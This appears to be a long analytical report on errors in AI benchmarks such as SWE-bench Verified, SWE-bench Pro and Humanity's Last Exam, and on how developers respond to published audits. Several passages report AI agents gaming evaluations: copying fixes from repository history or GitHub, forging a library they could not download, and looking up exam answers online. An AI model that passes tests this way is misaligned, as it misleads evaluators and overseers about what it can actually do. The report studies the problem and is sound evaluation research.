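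Removing the tasks that ABA flagged in trajectory mode raised average scores on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench 2 by almost 10%. The increase is only weak evidence that those tasks were faulty, because removing any tasks that models tend to fail raises scores. Wang and colleagues found that ABA also flagged many tasks that agents had passed, so it was not simply selecting the ones they had failed. After the flagged tasks were removed, the top three systems on SWE-bench Verified kept their ranks, but two lower-ranked systems moved by eight places. When Wang and colleagues removed only the tasks with major faults, most systems moved by at most two places.

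### What makes an audit usable

A developer needs evidence for each task before it can act on an audit. Xiao and Cai set a useful standard. For each finding, they identify the faulty part and the version of the benchmark, give an example that anyone can check, and explain how the fault affects scoring. The HAL leaderboard's maintainers responded quickly to Liu's report, which suggests that such detail helps, but this is a single case and involves maintainers, not a frontier developer.

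The audit should also come with a corrected version of the benchmark, with its own version number so that nobody confuses old scores with new ones. The platinum benchmarks and MMLU-Redux show that outsiders can produce cleaned sets. Developers may be more likely to switch when a cleaned set is available, but these audits did not test that.

Rescoring models shows the developer whether the errors matter. There is strong evidence that corrections can change scores, and the repaired tax scorer is the clearest example. Developers may pay more attention when their own model's score changes, but this is only an inference from their incentives. The same reasoning suggests that they will adopt a correction more readily when it helps them.

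Finally, the critic can offer the fix to the benchmark's maintainers, which may spare the critic from persuading each company separately. This too is mostly inference. Terminal-Bench 2's maintainers did fix faulty tasks, but they acted without seeing ABA's findings. HAL's maintainers left the scores unchanged.

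## The SWE-bench case, from first critiques to retirement

The SWE-bench family of coding benchmarks has a two-year record of audits like these and of what developers did afterwards. Researchers were publicly reporting faults in these benchmarks by October 2024. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the best-known version and recommended a successor, but it withdrew that recommendation in July.

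### How SWE-bench grades a model

The original SWE-bench, released in 2023, has 2,294 tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. Each task starts from an issue, meaning a bug report or feature request on the code-hosting site GitHub, that a programmer has since resolved. The model gets the text of the issue and the project's code from before the fix, and writes a change to the code, called a patch. Tests that the model has not seen then check the patch. Some fail on the old code and should pass after a correct fix. The others already pass on the old code and should still pass if the patch has not broken anything else. A task counts as solved only if every test passes.

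Programmers wrote most of these tests to check their own fix, which the benchmark calls the gold patch. A test can therefore be too strict, which lowers scores by rejecting correct patches that differ from the gold patch in details the issue doesn't specify. It can also be too weak, which raises scores by accepting patches that don't solve the problem.

OpenAI tried to remove the unfair tasks in 2024. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) recounts that three software engineers independently reviewed each of 1,699 problems. That August the company published 500 of them as SWE-bench Verified, and scores on it became standard in launch announcements, including OpenAI's own.

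### The critiques of 2024 and 2025

Outside researchers mostly objected that the benchmark was too easy to pass. *SWE-Bench+* (Aleithan, Xue and colleagues, 2024) compared 251 passing patches, all from one agent running GPT-4, with the human fixes. In 82 cases, the issue or the discussion below it already spelled out the solution. In another 78, the patch was wrong, incomplete or in a different part of the code. Without these cases, the agent's score fell from 12.47% to 3.97% on the full benchmark and from 22.4% to 10% on Verified.

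The claim about leaked solutions is the weaker half of this critique. Aleithan and colleagues counted solutions in the discussion because they understood that models receive it, but OpenAI describes a set-up in which the model sees only the original issue. It is also debatable whether solutions in the issue itself are a flaw. In *What skills does SWE-bench Verified evaluate?*, a review for Epoch AI, Brand and Denain (2025) argued that real bug reports often suggest a fix, so a realistic benchmark should include some that do.

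*Are "Solved Issues" in SWE-bench Really Solved Correctly?* (Wang, Pradel and Liu, 2025) provided stronger evidence that the benchmark's tests were weak. Wang and her colleagues found that the harness ran only the test files that the original programmers had changed along with their fix. When they ran all the available tests on patches from three agents, 7.8% of the patches that had passed on Verified failed. They also used a language model to write tests that would expose differences between the agents' patches and the gold patches, then judged a sample of the differing patches by hand. Overall, they estimated that the agents' scores were about six points too high.

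In *UTBoost*, Yu, Zhu and colleagues (2025) likewise generated extra tests and found 26 tasks in Verified whose tests let wrong patches through. One task asked for a curve-fitting function that could handle missing data. Its test covered only the case where both inputs had gaps, so a patch that crashed when only one did still passed. The researchers also fixed the software that reads results from the test logs. Together, the corrections changed the rank of 11 entries on the Verified leaderboard, about a quarter of the total.

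Another fault let agents look up the answer. The tasks came with the project's version history, which in some cases included later changes, among them the fix. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (Dan, Da and colleagues, 2026) traces the discovery to a 2025 report on SWE-bench's public issue tracker. The SWE-bench team confirmed that its code for hiding later history had failed, and patched it. This is the period's clearest case of a critique being acted on, though by the benchmark's maintainers rather than a frontier developer.

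### Epoch AI's lower estimate

In June 2025 Brand and Denain judged the error rate in Verified to be relatively low, between 5% and 10%. They found 85 tasks that none of the five best submissions on the leaderboard had solved, examined 40 of them, and judged 14 (35%) invalid. If the same share of all 85 is invalid, about 30 tasks are invalid, or 6% of the benchmark. Applying the same rate to tasks that only one or two of the five submissions had solved brings the total to 10%.

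This estimate is consistent with the earlier critiques because it covers the opposite kind of error. Brand and Denain looked for unclear issues and overly strict tests. They mentioned weak tests separately, as a reason scores might be too high. They also rated the risk of contamination as high, since the projects are popular and public, and half the issues date from 2020 or earlier.

### OpenAI's audit of February 2026

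On February 23, 2026, OpenAI published a much harsher assessment. It had selected 138 tasks that its o3 model did not solve consistently in 64 attempts. At least six engineers reviewed each task, and another team rechecked every fault they flagged. OpenAI reported serious faults in 59.4% of the 138, or 82 tasks. Its percentages imply that 49 of these had tests that required unstated details of the code, 26 had tests for features not requested in the issue, and seven had other faults.

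One of the strict tests, from the Python code checker pylint, imported a function called `get_annotation`. That name appeared nowhere in the issue, so a correct patch that used any other name failed. A task from the mathematics library SymPy had the other common fault. Its tests covered three bugs that the original programmers had fixed together, but its description covered only one.

Even if the 362 tasks that OpenAI did not review are all sound, the 82 tasks make up 16.4% of Verified. That is well above Epoch AI's estimate of 5–10%, and even further above the 21 tasks in which the ABA agent, which read only the task files, reported major faults. Chance is unlikely to explain the gap with Epoch AI. Epoch AI checked 40 tasks, so its 35% could easily be off by about 15 points, but that is not enough to reach 59.4%. The teams probably used different standards for deciding whether a task was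 unfair or just hard. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* page, where it publishes its own runs of the benchmark, is now labeled "Flawed" but still repeats the 5–10% estimate.

OpenAI's other objection was contamination. For each task, it had GPT-5 question a version of OpenAI's own GPT-5.2, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and Google's Gemini 3 Flash over 15 turns to see what they could recall. All three reproduced gold patches or details of the problem text for some tasks, and Gemini did so from a task's identification number alone. The post gives examples without a count, so it is good evidence that contamination exists but doesn't show how common it is. GPT-5 also had access to the gold patch during the questioning and could have given hints, although OpenAI used another model to check the worst cases for this.

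OpenAI stopped reporting Verified scores, asked other developers to do the same and recommended SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark from Scale AI. It said the same questioning had turned up fewer and milder cases of contamination in Pro. The post describes no comparable review of Pro's tests, although faulty tests were half of its case against Verified.

### How models pass tasks that should be impossible

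OpenAI described the 82 faulty tasks as extremely difficult or impossible even for the most capable model or human. A model that failed all of them and passed every other task would score 418 out of 500, or 83.6%. Anthropic then reported 93.9% for Claude Mythos Preview, which is about 470 tasks. Even if all of its roughly 30 failures were among the 82 faulty tasks, the model passed about 52 of them. OpenAI had already seen this happen on a smaller scale, when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible.

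Lucky guesses can account for only a small part of this. A model may well guess that a function for reading annotations is called `get_annotation`. But if it had a one-in-five chance of guessing the missing detail in each task, it would pass about 16 of the 82, and passing 52 would be practically impossible. An expected 52 passes would require a success rate of 63% per task, and at that rate the code or the model's training must contain clues to the answer.

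Contamination fits better. One task from the web framework Django needed a parameter called `edit_only`, which the issue did not explicitly require. GPT-5.2's written reasoning named the parameter and roughly which version of Django had introduced it. That information comes from public documentation, and an experienced Django programmer might know it too, so it does not necessarily show that the model had memorized the benchmark's answer.

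Some kinds of recall help a model much more than others. Remembering which file to change saves it some searching, while remembering the patch gives it the arbitrary function name that a strict test requires. *Schrödinger's Code Repository* (2026) tests what a model recalls by revealing an issue piece by piece, without access to the code. It uses four categories, from least recall to most: no valid recall, the names of the affected files, the logic of the fix, and the patch or tests themselves.

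Anthropic responded to the contamination problem by screening for memorisation, looking for signs that a model had reproduced a known fix instead of working one out. Such a screen can remove suspect successes from a comparison between models, but it only catches memorisation that leaves a trace, and it doesn't fix tests that reject correct work. It is also hard to apply to the tasks that OpenAI criticised, because when a test accepts only the gold patch's function name, every passing patch will contain that name, whether the model remembered it or inferred it.

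The remaining explanation is that many of the 82 tasks were hard but not impossible. OpenAI had chosen tasks that o3 did not solve *consistently*, so o3 may have solved some of them at least once in its 64 attempts. Because programmers follow conventions, a model that reads the surrounding code closely can also often infer a name or an expected behaviour. An engineer who rewrote the faulty SymPy function thoroughly might fix all three bugs after reading about one.

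Later evidence from SWE-bench Pro partly supports this. Of 27 tasks whose instructions needed repair, 18 were failed by every configuration that Dan and colleagues tried before the repair, but at least one configuration solved each of the other nine despite the defects. Some faults stop every model, while others only make a task harder or favor models that have memorized the solution.

The total scores cannot show how much of Mythos Preview's result came from memory and how much from skill. Separating the two would require its result on each of the 82 tasks and the memorisation screen's result for each. The arithmetic does show that 83.6% was never a real ceiling, so a score above it does not prove contamination.

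### The critics of SWE-bench Pro

SWE-bench Pro has 731 public tasks in Python, Go, JavaScript and TypeScript. Each task adds a written list of requirements to the problem statement, because unstated requirements had been a problem in Verified.

The day after OpenAI recommended SWE-Bench Pro, the LessWrong forum post *SWE-Bench Pro is even worse* urged developers not to switch to it. Its author had audited 100 random tasks using Claude's analysis and found that many tests barely checked the requested feature. Many of the requirement lists also went far beyond what the tests needed and described the gold patch itself. One task's tests enforced a mistake by the original programmers, who had made an "is not one of" operator behave exactly like "is one of". The benchmark had copied their test before they corrected it. A commenter later reported auditing the whole set and finding 15–24% of the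 tasks unsolvable. The commenter had raised this with the maintainers and received no reply. These individual audits were less thoroughly checked than OpenAI's, but they were public months before OpenAI changed its mind.

The version-history fault had also returned in SWE-bench Pro. According to Dan and colleagues, someone reported it to Pro's maintainers in 2025. The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) encountered it when moving its public dashboard of model scores to Pro. CAIS's *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro* describes agents finding fixes in the history or downloading them from GitHub. CAIS hid the history and blocked GitHub in its own copy, and warned that the official copy might still be vulnerable.

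In late May 2026 the startup Datacurve published the critique that drew press attention. It randomly sampled 30 tasks from Pro, ran ten model configurations three times on each, and had a language model judge whether the patches worked. According to VentureBeat's *DeepSWE blows up the AI coding leaderboard, crowns GPT-5.5*, Pro's tests accepted wrong solutions 8.5% of the time and rejected correct ones 24% of the time. The article adds these figures and concludes that the grading system is wrong on about a third of attempts, which is right only if both are shares of all attempts. If the 24% is a share of only the correct solutions, the overall error rate must be below 24%.

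Datacurve also reported that Claude Opus 4.6 and 4.7 took the fix from the version history in more than 12% of the attempts it reviewed. This accounted for about a quarter of Opus 4.6's passes and 18% of Opus 4.7's. The two GPT models VentureBeat names never did it.

Datacurve had a commercial interest in these findings. It released them together with DeepSWE, its own rival benchmark, on which it measured error rates of about 1% or less. It supplies code data to companies that train models, according to its own description on the site of the startup accelerator Y Combinator. Scale AI, which maintains the benchmark Datacurve criticized, is in the same business. The version-history claim is easier to trust than the error rates, because CAIS saw the same behaviour and anyone can inspect the files. The error rates rest on 30 tasks and on a language model's verdicts.

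### OpenAI's second audit

In July 2026 OpenAI published its own audit of SWE-bench Pro, *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*. An automated filter marked 286 of the 731 tasks as suspect. AI agents then investigated these tasks by running tests and reading the surrounding code, and a researcher made the final decisions. This process found 200 broken tasks, or 27.4% of the benchmark. In a separate review, five engineers examined each suspect task, and 249 tasks, or 34.1%, were found to be broken. OpenAI settled on an estimate of about 30% and retracted its recommendation of the benchmark.

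Neither group reviewed the 445 tasks that the filter had passed, so both counts may be too low. The groups also disagreed about the kind of fault. The engineers most often chose weak tests as the main problem for 9.4% of the benchmark, compared with 4.1% for the agents.

Pro presents the same puzzle as Verified. By the agents' figures, about 23% of the tasks had faults that should make a model fail, excluding weak tests, which don't stop a model from passing. A model that failed all of those tasks would score at most about 77%, yet OpenAI notes that the best reported score had reached 80.3%. Looking up the answers plausibly explains part of this on Pro. Dan and colleagues found that one frontier model had copied fixes from GitHub on 351 of the tasks it solved, and that only 237 of those successes held up after they blocked the site.

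### The repaired version

Dan and colleagues at Scale AI and Reflection AI released SWE-Bench Pro V2 in October 2026. They repaired 391 of the 731 tasks and discarded 89, so 480 tasks (66%) had a fault of their own or a change to their files. The table counts each task once, under its main defect.

| Main defect | Repaired | Discarded |
|---|---|---|
| Tests require something the instructions never state | 119 | 22 |
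| Instructions contradict the tests | 10 | 5 |
| Instructions give away the solution or the tests | 18 | 4 |
| Tests miss part of the change or check incidental details | 1 | 33 |
| Fault in the grading software or the task's environment | 228 | 19 |
| Other | 15 | 6 |
| Total | 391 | 89 |

The 66% is not directly comparable with OpenAI's 30%. More than half of the 480 tasks were included because of problems with the grading software or the environment, and many of those repairs only stopped the harness from running unrelated tests. The first four rows, which cover faults in the instructions and tests, total 212 tasks, or 29%. That is close to OpenAI's figure, although the two teams used different categories.

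When engineers rewrote a task's instructions in response to an audit finding, a colleague who had seen neither the original task nor the gold patch wrote a solution from the new text. The team kept the rewrite only if that solution passed the hidden tests. They also removed the version history, cut off network access while the agent worked, and graded each patch in a fresh copy of the environment. The last step blocked a trick in which an agent forged a software library it could not download.

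On the 642 remaining tasks, Claude Opus 5 scored 99.4%, and the weakest of the eleven systems tested scored 87.2%. Part of the rise comes from discarding tasks, but the repairs also contributed, since all the frontier systems now solve 15 of the 18 tasks that every configuration had failed before. V2 is therefore a much fairer test, but it can no longer rank the leading models. Dan and colleagues add a set of 51 harder tasks, but these do not separate the top four systems either. They also acknowledge that their changes do not address memorisation, since the fixes were public before the models existed.

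### Who kept reporting the scores

OpenAI urged other developers to drop Verified, but Anthropic still reported the 93.9% score for Mythos Preview after the February audit, pointing to its memorisation screens. Epoch AI also kept running the benchmark, using 484 of the 500 tasks. It removes later repository history and blocks network access to keep models from looking up the fixes, but this does not address overly strict tests.

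OpenAI had followed its own advice on SWE-bench Pro, and CAIS lists a score of 57.7% that the company reported for GPT-5.4. There is less evidence about reporting after the July retraction. Dan and colleagues wrote in October that Pro scores were widely reported in model releases, but they did not say which of those releases had come out since July.

### How much credit the outside critics can claim

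OpenAI dropped one benchmark, which counts as at least a reporting change under the grades set out earlier. It then withdrew its support for another. That changed its public advice, which does not by itself amount to a change in its own testing. OpenAI does not credit an outside audit in either post for finding the flaws it reports.

The evidence that outside critiques influenced the February decision is weak. The academic critiques had been public for up to 16 months, but they mostly concerned tests that were too weak, while OpenAI's audit concerned tests that were too strict. The warnings about contamination are a closer match, though many people had made them. OpenAI also had sufficient reasons of its own. Its staff had noticed GPT-5.2 solving tasks it should have failed, and progress on the benchmark had slowed, with the top score rising only from 74.9% to 80.9% in six months. Models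 from its rival Anthropic had also led on Verified for most of the benchmark's history, according to METR's *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026), a study of whether project maintainers would accept passing patches.

It is harder to tell whether outside critiques prompted the July retraction, and the evidence that they did is moderate at best. The LessWrong post had called for almost exactly this outcome, and Datacurve's critique had reached the press two months earlier. But OpenAI had just audited Verified and presented its review of Pro as a similar exercise, so it might have done the review without being prompted.

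The link is strongest for the maintainers of Pro. Dan et al. cite the 2025 report about the version history and a second one from 2026, and they removed the history from every task. They also cite OpenAI's July audit and the papers by Aleithan et al., Wang et al. and Yu et al. Datacurve is not in their reference list, although VentureBeat had connected Datacurve's findings to the 2026 report.

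## Why benchmarks with published errors stay in model reports

Developers often keep reporting a benchmark after someone has published its errors, and they rarely warn readers about them. OpenAI abandoned SWE-bench Verified in February 2026, yet Anthropic reported a score of 96.0% on it when it released Claude Opus 5 in July. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5 repeats the statement that human engineers verified each problem as solvable, but doesn't mention OpenAI's audit. Developers also keep reporting tests of general knowledge and science that have published errors.

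### What developers still report

The table covers the Opus 5 card, Anthropic's February *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.6, and *GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's launch announcement from September. ABA is the auditing agent that Wang and colleagues ran on 168 benchmarks. MMMLU and Global MMLU are versions of MMLU in other languages.

| Benchmark | Published evidence of errors | Reported for | Caveat about the errors |
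|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU in translation | Gema and colleagues: 6.49% of the English questions | Opus 4.6 (MMMLU), Opus 5 (Global MMLU) | None |
| GPQA Diamond | ABA: major faults in 5 of 198 questions | Opus 4.6, GPT-6 Astra | None |
| Humanity's Last Exam | ABA: major faults in 137 of 500 questions | Opus 4.6, Opus 5, GPT-6 Astra | Opus 5: only steps against leaked answers; GPT-6 Astra: none |
| τ²-bench | Anthropic: loopholes in the airline section | Opus 4.6, without that section | Anthropic explains the omission |
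| Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Maintainers: 18 of 89 tasks needed repair | Opus 4.6 | None |
| OSWorld | Original team: issued a corrected version | Opus 4.6 (OSWorld-Verified) | Corrected version named |
| FrontierMath | Epoch AI: errors in 42% of problems | GPT-6 Astra (Tier 4, v2) | Corrected version named |

Humanity's Last Exam (HLE), the most striking case, has 2,500 questions meant to be hard even for specialists. ABA's error count may be too high, since it flags some valid questions as errors. But the research organization FutureHouse also disputed many of the chemistry and biology answers, and another outside team published a revised set, HLE-Verified.

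Anthropic takes great care over a different problem with HLE, which is that models can find the answers online. When it tested Opus 5 with web access, it blocked sites known to discuss the questions. It also had another Claude model read every transcript for signs that Opus 5 had looked up answers, and marked confirmed cases wrong. For Opus 4.6, it lowered the published score from 53.1% to 53.0% after an improved check found three more cases of cheating. The Opus 5 card describes no comparable check of the answer key, although errors in the key could affect hundreds of questions.

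One likely reason is that finding a wrong answer key takes a subject expert, while a developer can find cheating in its own logs. Undetected cheating also inflates the developer's score and could embarrass it later. A wrong key usually lowers the score, so nobody will accuse the developer of benefiting from it.

These documents come from only two developers, so they don't show how Google, Meta and xAI handle the same errors. HLE is popular well beyond Anthropic and OpenAI, though. *Benchmark Health Index* (Zhu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) collected scores from the technical reports of 117 models released between 2025 and April 2026. Of these, 56 had an HLE score and 47 had one on MMLU-Pro, a harder successor to MMLU. The counts don't show whether the reports mentioned errors.

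HLE was still in use in November, when Anthropic reported 74.2% for Claude Fable 5.2 with tools, according to TecAdmin's *November 2026 AI Models* (2026). OpenAI may be moving away from it, since the launch graphs for GPT-6.2 Astra that thezvi lists in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* include neither HLE nor GPQA Diamond. But those graphs cover only some of the results and don't show why the two benchmarks are missing.

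### Removal for errors and removal for saturation

Benchmarks disappear from developers' reports more often because of saturation, meaning that the best models have become too close to tell apart, than because of outside criticism. In *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models*, Agarwal and Jain (2026) found no reported scores on the original MMLU or on MATH-500, a set of mathematics problems, for GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5, Moonshot's Kimi K3 or Alibaba's Qwen3.8-Max. They attribute this to saturation. The Indian developer Sarvam AI, whose model trails the leaders on harder tests, still reports both.

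The translated versions of MMLU support that explanation. Errors in the answer key carry over into a translation unless someone corrects them, so if Anthropic had dropped the English test because of its errors, it would have had the same reason to drop Global MMLU.

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, offer a way to measure saturation. They studied 60 text benchmarks and found that nearly half were saturated, with older ones more often affected. Their index compares the gap between the first and fifth best scores with the uncertainty in that gap:

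R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

S = exp(−R²)

Here s₁ and s₅ are the two scores, and SE is the standard error of the difference between them. The saturation index, S, approaches 1 as that difference becomes small compared with SE. To keep very large benchmarks from dominating the results, Akhtar and colleagues calculate SE as if each benchmark had only the square root of its actual number of questions.

In OpenAI's table for GPT-6 Astra, the best GPQA Diamond score is 96.0% and the fifth best is 93.7%, a gap of 2.3 percentage points. The method treats the benchmark's 198 questions as about 14, which gives a standard error of 8.3 points. The gap divided by the standard error, R, is then 0.28, and the saturation score, S, is 0.93, which Akhtar and colleagues call very high saturation. Counting all 198 questions lowers S to 0.34, which is moderate, but the gap is still too small to be statistically reliable.

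OpenAI therefore kept GPQA Diamond after it had largely stopped separating the leading models. The Opus 5 card has no section on GPQA Diamond, and Anthropic gives no reason for leaving it out. Artificial Analysis, a company that ranks models, lists GPQA Diamond, MMLU-Pro and the full HLE as legacy tests in its *Intelligence Benchmarking*, and its current index uses a version of HLE called HLE-Diamond.

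The data from Zhu and colleagues also suggest that saturation alone does not lead developers to drop a benchmark. They score each benchmark's remaining headroom from 0 to 1. AIME 2025, a high-school mathematics competition, scored only 0.12, yet developers reported results on it for 61 models, more than for HLE. HumanEval, an older coding test, had slightly more headroom at 0.17, but developers reported it for only four models. Developers seem to drop a saturated test once a replacement has become familiar, though these figures alone can't establish that.

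Anthropic's removal of τ²-bench is the clearest case of a benchmark being dropped because of errors. The benchmark has a model act as a customer-service agent who must follow a company's policies. One airline task marks a model as correct only if it refuses to change a basic economy booking. *claude opus 4.5 system card* (dave-engineer, 2025) quotes Anthropic's announcement that Claude Opus 4.5 found a legitimate alternative, which was to upgrade the cabin first and then change the flights. Anthropic's own system card for the model has a section on such loopholes.

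Three months later, Anthropic left the airline section out of its Opus 4.6 results because the maintainers had not yet addressed the loopholes it had reported. It kept the telecom section, on which the model scored 99.25%. Anthropic therefore removed a faulty test and kept a saturated one, the reverse of what happened with MMLU. But Anthropic had found the fault itself, and the fault had lowered its own model's score, so this case is weak evidence of how it responds to outside critics.

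The two causes of removal can also overlap. Akhtar and colleagues distinguish saturation from stagnation, in which the top models score close together but well below the maximum, sometimes because of defects in the benchmark. Errors can make the two hard to tell apart. In the Opus 4.6 card, five leading models scored between 89.5% and 91.8% on MMMLU. If 6.49% of the questions are faulty and models lose a mark on each, the best possible score is about 93.5%. A developer that drops such a test because scores have stopped rising may be responding to its errors without knowing it.

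A benchmark can rank highly for quality even if some of its answers are wrong. Zhu and colleagues combine three measures of roughly equal weight into a quality index: how well a benchmark separates models, how much headroom it has, and how many capable models have reported results on it. HLE ranked first of 158 benchmarks, with an index of 0.685. None of the three measures tests whether the answer key is correct, and two of them can raise a flawed benchmark's ranking. Wrong keys lower models' scores, which looks like headroom, and a test that developers keep reporting out of habit scores higher on the third measure.

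However, the errors probably have little effect on HLE's rank. If wrong answer keys lowered every model's score by 10 points, the headroom measure would rise by 0.10 and the overall index by about 0.036, which is less than HLE's lead of almost 0.10 over third-place SimpleQA.

### Which corrections spread

If saturation drives most removals, critics may do better to get a benchmark corrected than to get it dropped. Developers seem to adopt corrections quickly when they come from the benchmark's maintainer. The team behind OSWorld, which tests whether models can operate a computer, issued a corrected version called OSWorld-Verified. Anthropic used it for Opus 4.6 and amended the card soon after release to use the new name throughout. OpenAI used it too, judging by the GPT-5.5 launch table in BestHub's *GPT-5.5 Launches Overnight, Beats Claude Opus 4.7 in Key Programming Benchmarks*.

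FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems, followed the same course. Epoch AI, which maintains the benchmark, released a new version in *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (June 2026) that addressed errors in 42% of all the problems. By September, OpenAI was reporting scores on the corrected version for its own models and for three of Anthropic's. The link between this testing change and Epoch AI's correction is strong because OpenAI names the new version in its table. Adoption was even faster for Toolathlon, a benchmark of office and data tasks. Its creators released Toolathlon-Verified in June 2026, and Anthropic reported results on it in July.

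Terminal-Bench is a less certain example. All Things How, a technology site, compares Claude Opus 4.8 with OpenAI and Google models on version 2.1, which probably includes the maintainers' repairs to 2.0. OpenAI had moved to version 4.0 by September. New versions can also bring harder tasks, so a developer may switch because the old version is saturated and get the corrections only as a side effect.

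Corrected sets from outsiders have fared worse. MMLU-Redux, the platinum benchmarks and HLE-Verified appear in none of the three documents in the table. Some third-party corrections have spread, though. The Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba reported MMLU-Redux scores in their technical reports for DeepSeek-V3 and Qwen3. SWE-bench Verified, which OpenAI produced from a benchmark created by academics, spread further and became the standard version.

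In each of these cases, a developer could expect its rivals to use the same version. A maintainer can bring that about by replacing the files everyone downloads and updating the public leaderboard. OpenAI could do it because other companies wanted to compare their models with OpenAI's. An academic team that publishes a cleaned subset usually has neither advantage. FrontierMath fits this explanation but is a poor test of it, because most of its problems are secret, so outsiders could hardly have corrected them.

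Even a large developer can fail to get its corrections accepted. Anthropic changed some tasks and grading in OSWorld 2.0 when it tested Claude Fable 5.1. OpenAI instead used Claude scores obtained under the official settings in its own comparison table.

The correction of BenchCAD, which asks models to write code for three-dimensional parts, went better. Anthropic found that the prompt mixed up all four camera positions and that the grader rejected some valid shapes because of how the code expressed them. It fixed both faults, and the maintainers merged the fixes into the official version. OpenAI later printed Claude's BenchCAD scores and noted in a footnote that they reflected three modifications. One example of each outcome is weak evidence, but it supports taking a correction to the maintainer first.

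### Why a developer keeps a flawed test

The most convincing reason to keep the original version of a benchmark is that developers can compare their results with rivals' published scores. In the Opus 5 card, Anthropic took most competitors' scores from the competitors' own system cards or from leaderboards. If it switched to a corrected version that no rival had used, it would have to test the rivals' models itself or leave their columns blank.

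Anthropic has removed or corrected faulty problems in less established benchmarks. ProgramBench asks models to rebuild a program from its compiled form, and Anthropic excluded 34 of the 200 tasks because even the original program failed too many of the tests. It also excluded 16 of the 1,251 tasks in a legal benchmark because of defective data, and corrected reference answers in a mathematics benchmark. It removed nine problems from BioMysteryBench, a set of biology problems, "based on external feedback". This is a rare case of a frontier developer openly crediting outsiders for a correction, although it does not name them. Anthropic compared only its own models on ProgramBench and BioMysteryBench, so changing those benchmarks did not disrupt any comparison with a rival.

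This explanation fits HLE less well. The Opus 5 card gives no OpenAI score on HLE, so Anthropic had no comparison with OpenAI to preserve. It may have wanted a figure that others could cite, as OpenAI did two months later. There is also no agreed list of HLE's wrong answers, and if a developer chose its own list, readers would suspect it of removing the questions its model failed.

Correcting errors takes more work on some benchmarks than on others. Anthropic ran each of the 89 tasks in Terminal-Bench 2.0 fifteen times with Opus 4.6, a total of 1,335 runs, and made hundreds more with rivals' models. Repairing those tasks would mean repeating much of that work. On a question-and-answer test without tools, a developer that accepts a corrected key only has to regrade the answers it has stored. It can't do the same for a rival's model, because companies seldom publish their models' answers to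 each question. If they did, anyone could recalculate every score in the table, which would remove most of the work and much of the difficulty of comparing models.

Removing faulty questions usually raises scores, so a wish for high scores does not explain why developers keep flawed tests. When a model is close to a perfect score, that wish may even give its developer a reason to prefer the corrected test. GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on the corrected Tier 4 of FrontierMath, and OpenAI advertised the tier as saturated, which it could not have done if many of the answer keys had still been wrong.

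But a corrected benchmark also stops distinguishing the leading models sooner. Scale AI's repaired version of SWE-bench Pro could no longer rank them when it came out. A developer that wants a test with room for visible progress may prefer the uncorrected HLE for now, though that room could be running out. If ABA's error rate held for the whole exam and models lost a mark on every flagged question, the highest possible score would be about 73%, slightly below what Fable 5.2 achieved. Some of the flagged questions are probably answerable, and an estimate from 500 questions could be off by four points. Still, further gains on HLE may depend increasingly on questions with disputed answers.

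### When the errors do not cancel out

Developers can also argue that errors don't distort a comparison because every model faces the same ones. Anthropic left a few faulty checkers in Toolathlon unchanged because they "affect all models symmetrically". In one, the expected answer referred to a code repository that had since been renamed.

The argument holds only if the models do equally well on the faulty questions. Let e be the share of questions that are faulty. One model's lead over another is then:

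lead = (1 − e) × (lead on sound questions) + e × (lead on faulty questions)

If two models match the faulty keys equally often, the model that does better on the sound questions still scores higher, and its lead is only slightly too small. If they don't, the faulty questions can add or remove at most e, the error rate, from the lead. Only a lead larger than the error rate therefore guarantees that the leader is also ahead on the sound questions.

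Wrong answer keys can reverse the ranking of two models. Suppose that five of GPQA Diamond's 198 answer keys are wrong. Model A answers 190 of the 193 sound questions correctly. It also answers the other five correctly but gets no credit for them, so it scores 190 out of 198, or 96.0%. Model B answers only 187 of the sound questions correctly but matches four of the wrong keys. It scores 191, or 96.5%, and ranks higher although it gave fewer correct answers.

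In Land and Bikel's audit, stronger models tended to match wrong answer keys less often than weaker ones, while one reward model matched them unusually often. Grader errors can also affect some models more than others. BenchCAD's original grader rejected valid shapes from models such as GPT-5.5 because of their coding style, and the airline task in τ²-bench penalized a model for finding a solution that its designers had missed.

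The next table applies the formula to published scores. If the two models were level on the sound questions, the leader would have to match the faulty keys more often than the other model. The last column gives that difference in percentage points.

| Benchmark | Leader and other model | Lead in points | Faulty questions | Difference that cancels the lead |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | GPT-6 Astra, Gemini 3.8 Flash | 0.7 | 2.5% | 28 |
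| MMMLU | Gemini 3 Pro, Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.7 | 6.5% | 11 |
| HLE without tools | Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 | 0.2 | 27.4% | 0.7 |
| HLE with tools | Claude Fable 5.1, GPT-6 Astra | 7.8 | 27.4% | 28 |

The error rates for GPQA Diamond and HLE come from ABA. The rate for MMMLU comes from Gema and colleagues and assumes that the translations kept the English errors. These rates are rough, but the contrast between the rows does not depend on their exact values. On HLE without tools, a trivial difference in scores on the faulty questions could reverse the order of the two Claude models. On HLE with tools, Fable 5.1's lead over GPT-6 Astra is eleven times as large as Astra's lead on GPQA Diamond. Yet about the same difference in scores on the faulty questions would erase either lead, because HLE has so many more suspect questions.

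For GPQA Diamond, chance is a bigger worry than errors. A lead of 0.7 points is between one and two questions, and a different set of 198 questions could easily have reversed it. Toolathlon is even smaller, with 108 tasks worth 0.9 points each, so Opus 5's 0.7-point lead over Opus 4.8 there is less than one task. The renamed repository probably affected both models alike, but a single checker that treated them differently could have determined which came first.

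A developer could publish two scores, one on the official benchmark for comparability and one without the disputed questions for accuracy. Anthropic did something similar for prompts in the Opus 4.6 card, reporting 80.8% on SWE-bench Verified with its standard set-up and 81.4% with a modified prompt.

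## Construct validity critiques and what developers claim

A benchmark with a perfect answer key can still have weak construct validity, meaning that it doesn't measure the ability a developer advertises. Critics who raise this problem often accept the score but dispute the claim based on it, so correcting and rescoring the benchmark won't address their objection.

### From an ability to a claim

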